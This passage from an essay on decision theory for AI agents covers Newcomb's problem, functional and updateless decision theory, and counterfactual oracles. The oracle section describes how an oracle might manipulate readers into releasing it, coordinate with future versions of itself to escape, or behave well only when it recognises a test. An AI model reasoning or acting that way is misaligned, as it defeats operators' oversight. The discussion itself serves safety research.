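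Researchers have also tried exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action with some small probability and learns from the results. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, so Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that if it is too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one. This resembles the contrary rule, except that the agent now does take the different action. If the cloud agent explored in 0.1% of 10,000 decisions about whether to delete the bookings database, it would order about ten deletions.

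Without exploration, agents that reason with probabilities can indefinitely keep false beliefs about actions they don't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the action, the market cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bet next time.

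Even an agent that explores can draw the wrong conclusion about an action's consequences. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or dismisses it as an anomaly, but an applicant whose normal policy is to steal won't get the job. The agent therefore learns little from random thefts about what would happen if stealing were its normal policy.

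### A predictor that simulates the agent

The interviewer in that example responds to what the agent would do, and so does the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

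Suppose the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the agent, and assume for now that she always runs it without error. A policy then has to cover both the simulated choice and the real one.

| Choice when simulated | Choice when real | The real agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |

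The best policy is to take one box when simulated and both when the choice is real, but an agent can't follow it if the simulation is exact. The copy sees the same boxes, has the same memories and runs the same program, so the agent has no evidence about which choice is real. An agent that chose at random might get the $1,001,000 by luck, but it couldn't ensure that outcome.

That leaves the first two rows. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers get an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

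If the agent could see a flaw in the simulation, it could follow the third row. The predictor would then have misjudged the agent, just as testers misjudge an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Aaronson's *Dude, it's like you read my mind* argues that predicting someone requires a copy of them. A person could base her decision on anything, such as whether the letters in a few childhood memories add up to an odd number. A predictor who could always get this right would need to know everything else about her too, and so would have to run a copy. She then can't know whether she is the original. The argument works for a predictor who is right whatever method she uses, but one who is right 99% of the time may need much less than a copy.

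### What the causal theorist can say

Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose based on what its act would cause. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already decided whether to put the money in the box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Defenders of the theory accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality, and that an agent can't be blamed for having been among those predicted to take both boxes.

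The possibility of being the copy gives even a causal theorist a reason to take one box, as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues. If she is the copy, her choice comes before the predictor fills the box and causes her to fill it. Let q be the probability that she is the copy, and suppose she cares as much about the real agent's money as about her own. She should take one box if

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

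which holds whenever q is above about 0.1%. This needs no new theory of choice, but it does need the right values. A copy that cares only about what happens to itself gains nothing by filling a box for somebody else. It also does nothing for an agent who is sure that she is the original.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends one box without relying on that doubt. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results wherever that function is computed. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. An agent that imagines taking both boxes should therefore imagine that its model took both boxes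 too.

Functional decision theory distinguishes subjunctive dependence, in which two systems' behavior depends on the same function, from mere correlation. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that someone has the lesion, but deciding to smoke doesn't affect whether they have it, so the theory recommends smoking for people who enjoy it.

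Yudkowsky and Soares's best argument concerns promises made in advance. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke. They ask why she should need a contract to become a one-boxer if she already wants to be one. Causal theorists can answer that a disposition to act irrationally is often useful. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) defends functional decision theory.

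### Counterfactual mugging and updateless reasoning

The agent stands to gain from its choice in Newcomb's problem, but not in the case described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

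Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both causal decision theory and its evidential rival, which chooses the act that would be the best news, as recommending refusal.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. It tells an agent to act as its earlier self would have wanted it to commit to acting. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

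Σ P(w) U(w, π)

where P(w) is the probability it gave to each possible world w before it saw the coin, and U(w, π) is the value of that world if the agent follows π. Information still affects the act, since a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. But the worlds that an observation rules out keep their weight.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game without Omega. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she would show a low card, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents each time. To keep Bob from learning when her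 card is high, she has to accept a loss when it is low.

Whether an agent should pay Omega depends on which predictors it expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 only to people who would refuse Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only when p is below about 33%, because 4,950(1 − p) must be greater than 10,000p. Another commenter posted as Omega, announced that the coin had come up tails, and asked every reader for $100. A reply pointed out that nobody had a reason to believe it. An artificial agent that paid because of such a claim would be easy to defraud.

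The earlier self must also have foreseen every situation, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can do that, even in principle. Such an agent will sometimes think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

### Critics of functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why, as a referee for a philosophy journal, he recommended major revisions to a paper on the theory. In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone who could escape by making a single payment of $1. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

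His technical objection is harder to dismiss. An agent whose function in fact outputs "one box" has to suppose that the same function outputs "both boxes", which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from an impossibility, so the supposition would imply that the opaque box is full, that it is empty and that it contains a round square. The five-and-ten problem has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for handling such suppositions.

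Schwarz would instead get the benefits by changing what the agent cares about. Someone who cares about her accomplice's prison sentence will stay silent whichever decision theory she follows, and someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in won't attract blackmailers. Neither trait leads a causal decision theorist to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise.

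In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives a more dramatic case, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left because the simulated agent took Right. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends Left, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the better outcome when no uncertainty remains.

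Demski replies in the comments that this is like losing a bet at extremely favourable odds and then calling the bet irrational. A policy of taking Left saves $100 nearly every time and kills the agent with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Before the prediction, it is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. This calculation is correct, but it shows which policy to install in advance, while MacAskill asks what to do once the bomb is visible.

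Another commenter notes that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, an agent who sees a bomb knows it isn't the simulation, and even updateless theory lets it take Right. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether it is real or simulated. A purely selfish agent would still take Right, because a simulated agent about to end has nothing to lose and a real one would burn if it took Left. Updateless theory can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world and not to one individual's place in them.

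MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none. The calculator may be computing something different, or the minus sign may just mean plus in that country. And if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor might rely only on nationality. Her algorithm would be nothing like the agent's, so the theory would seem to recommend taking both boxes.

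MacAskill thinks a causal theorist can judge acts and dispositions separately, so that the right sort of person to be sometimes performs the wrong act. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) similarly insists that theories of rational choice are not about how to program an AI. A reply objects that this settles the dispute by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as deadlocked. A designer can act without resolving it, because choosing a program before anyone simulates it means choosing a policy, and the two camps agree far more often about which policy to choose.

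### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately use a counterfactual choice. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If investors trust its forecast that a company will fail, they may sell their shares and cause the failure. A powerful oracle might even write an answer that persuades its readers to release it.

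In their design, a random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and the operators shut it down before anyone reads its answer. If the question asks for a quantity F and the oracle answers o, its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the oracle the highest average reward for stating the expected value of F. The oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by persuading a reader, and its best answer is the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer.

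Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, an oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure would make the profit 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read the answers, but not when people did, since publishing the 6 raises the profit to 7.8.

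The operators therefore get an honest answer to a slightly different question from the one they asked. The design works only for questions that an automatic system can check. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

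*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion, also notes that if erasures are rare, the oracle seldom gets useful feedback and learns slowly, and that the automatic checker becomes the obvious target for manipulation. The design also assumes that the oracle optimizes only its current reward. One participant notes that an oracle using functional or updateless reasoning might also optimize for the success of later versions of itself, and so still try to escape. *Oracle paper* records a related worry that an oracle could coordinate with similar oracles just by predicting that they will reason as it does, and the reply that rewards cover only one episode. But rewarding a system for one episode does not guarantee that the trained system will optimize only for that episode.

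*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle AI is safer only to the extent that it ignores the effects of its own predictions. It also concludes that some counterfactuals researchers don't know how to implement are safer than the ones they do. The reasoning that helps an agent in Newcomb's problem would make such an oracle more dangerous, so a designer can't assume that this reasoning improves every system.

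### When to ignore a simulated choice

An agent is right to ignore a simulated choice when nothing outside its own reasoning responds to that choice. When the cloud agent imagines deleting the bookings database, no predictor fills a box in response and no customer loses a booking. Even functional decision theory wouldn't require the agent to carry out the deletion for consistency. Under that theory, the right choice is the one that works out best across all the places the agent makes it, and an agent should never repeat a choice merely because a simulation contained it.

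Ignoring the simulated choice is a mistake when someone else runs the agent, or a good model of it, and makes something real depend on the result. The agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real situation, and must care about what the result changes. Language models make this less far-fetched than it was in 1969, because anyone with access to a model can run it on the same text many times.

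Suppose the company lets the cloud agent buy storage that is worth $15,000 to the company. A supplier would sell for $10,000, but first runs the same model privately to find the highest price it accepts. If the agent accepts anything below $15,000, the supplier asks for $14,900 and the company gains $100. If the agent refuses anything above $10,000, the supplier asks for $10,000 and the company gains $5,000. Even if the supplier misjudges the agent 1% of the time and loses the sale, the second policy still gains $4,950 on average. An agent that treated the supplier's trial as meaningless would cost its company money. A causal decision theorist would also choose the second policy if she could set it before the trial.

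The policy carries over from the simulation because the same program will face the same offer again, but even here the simulated acceptance is not a commitment.

The leak criterion can accommodate this if the description of the real situation includes who is simulating the agent and what they will do with the result. Those are facts about the world, so the agent may act on them once it has evidence for them. It would still be a leak if the agent's real choice changed only because it had imagined the supplier's trial more vividly.

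The five-and-ten problem needs a different addition. The agent in it could score zero on the leak test, because it acts only on the summary that taking the $10 bill would yield nothing. That summary is wrong because the agent derived it from the fact that it won't take the bill. A permitted summary should therefore never base an option's value on a prediction that the agent will reject that option. This is easy to check when the forecast comes from a separate world model that takes the action as an input, as in Sutton's Dyna. It is much harder when the forecast includes the agent itself, and nobody yet has a general method for that case.
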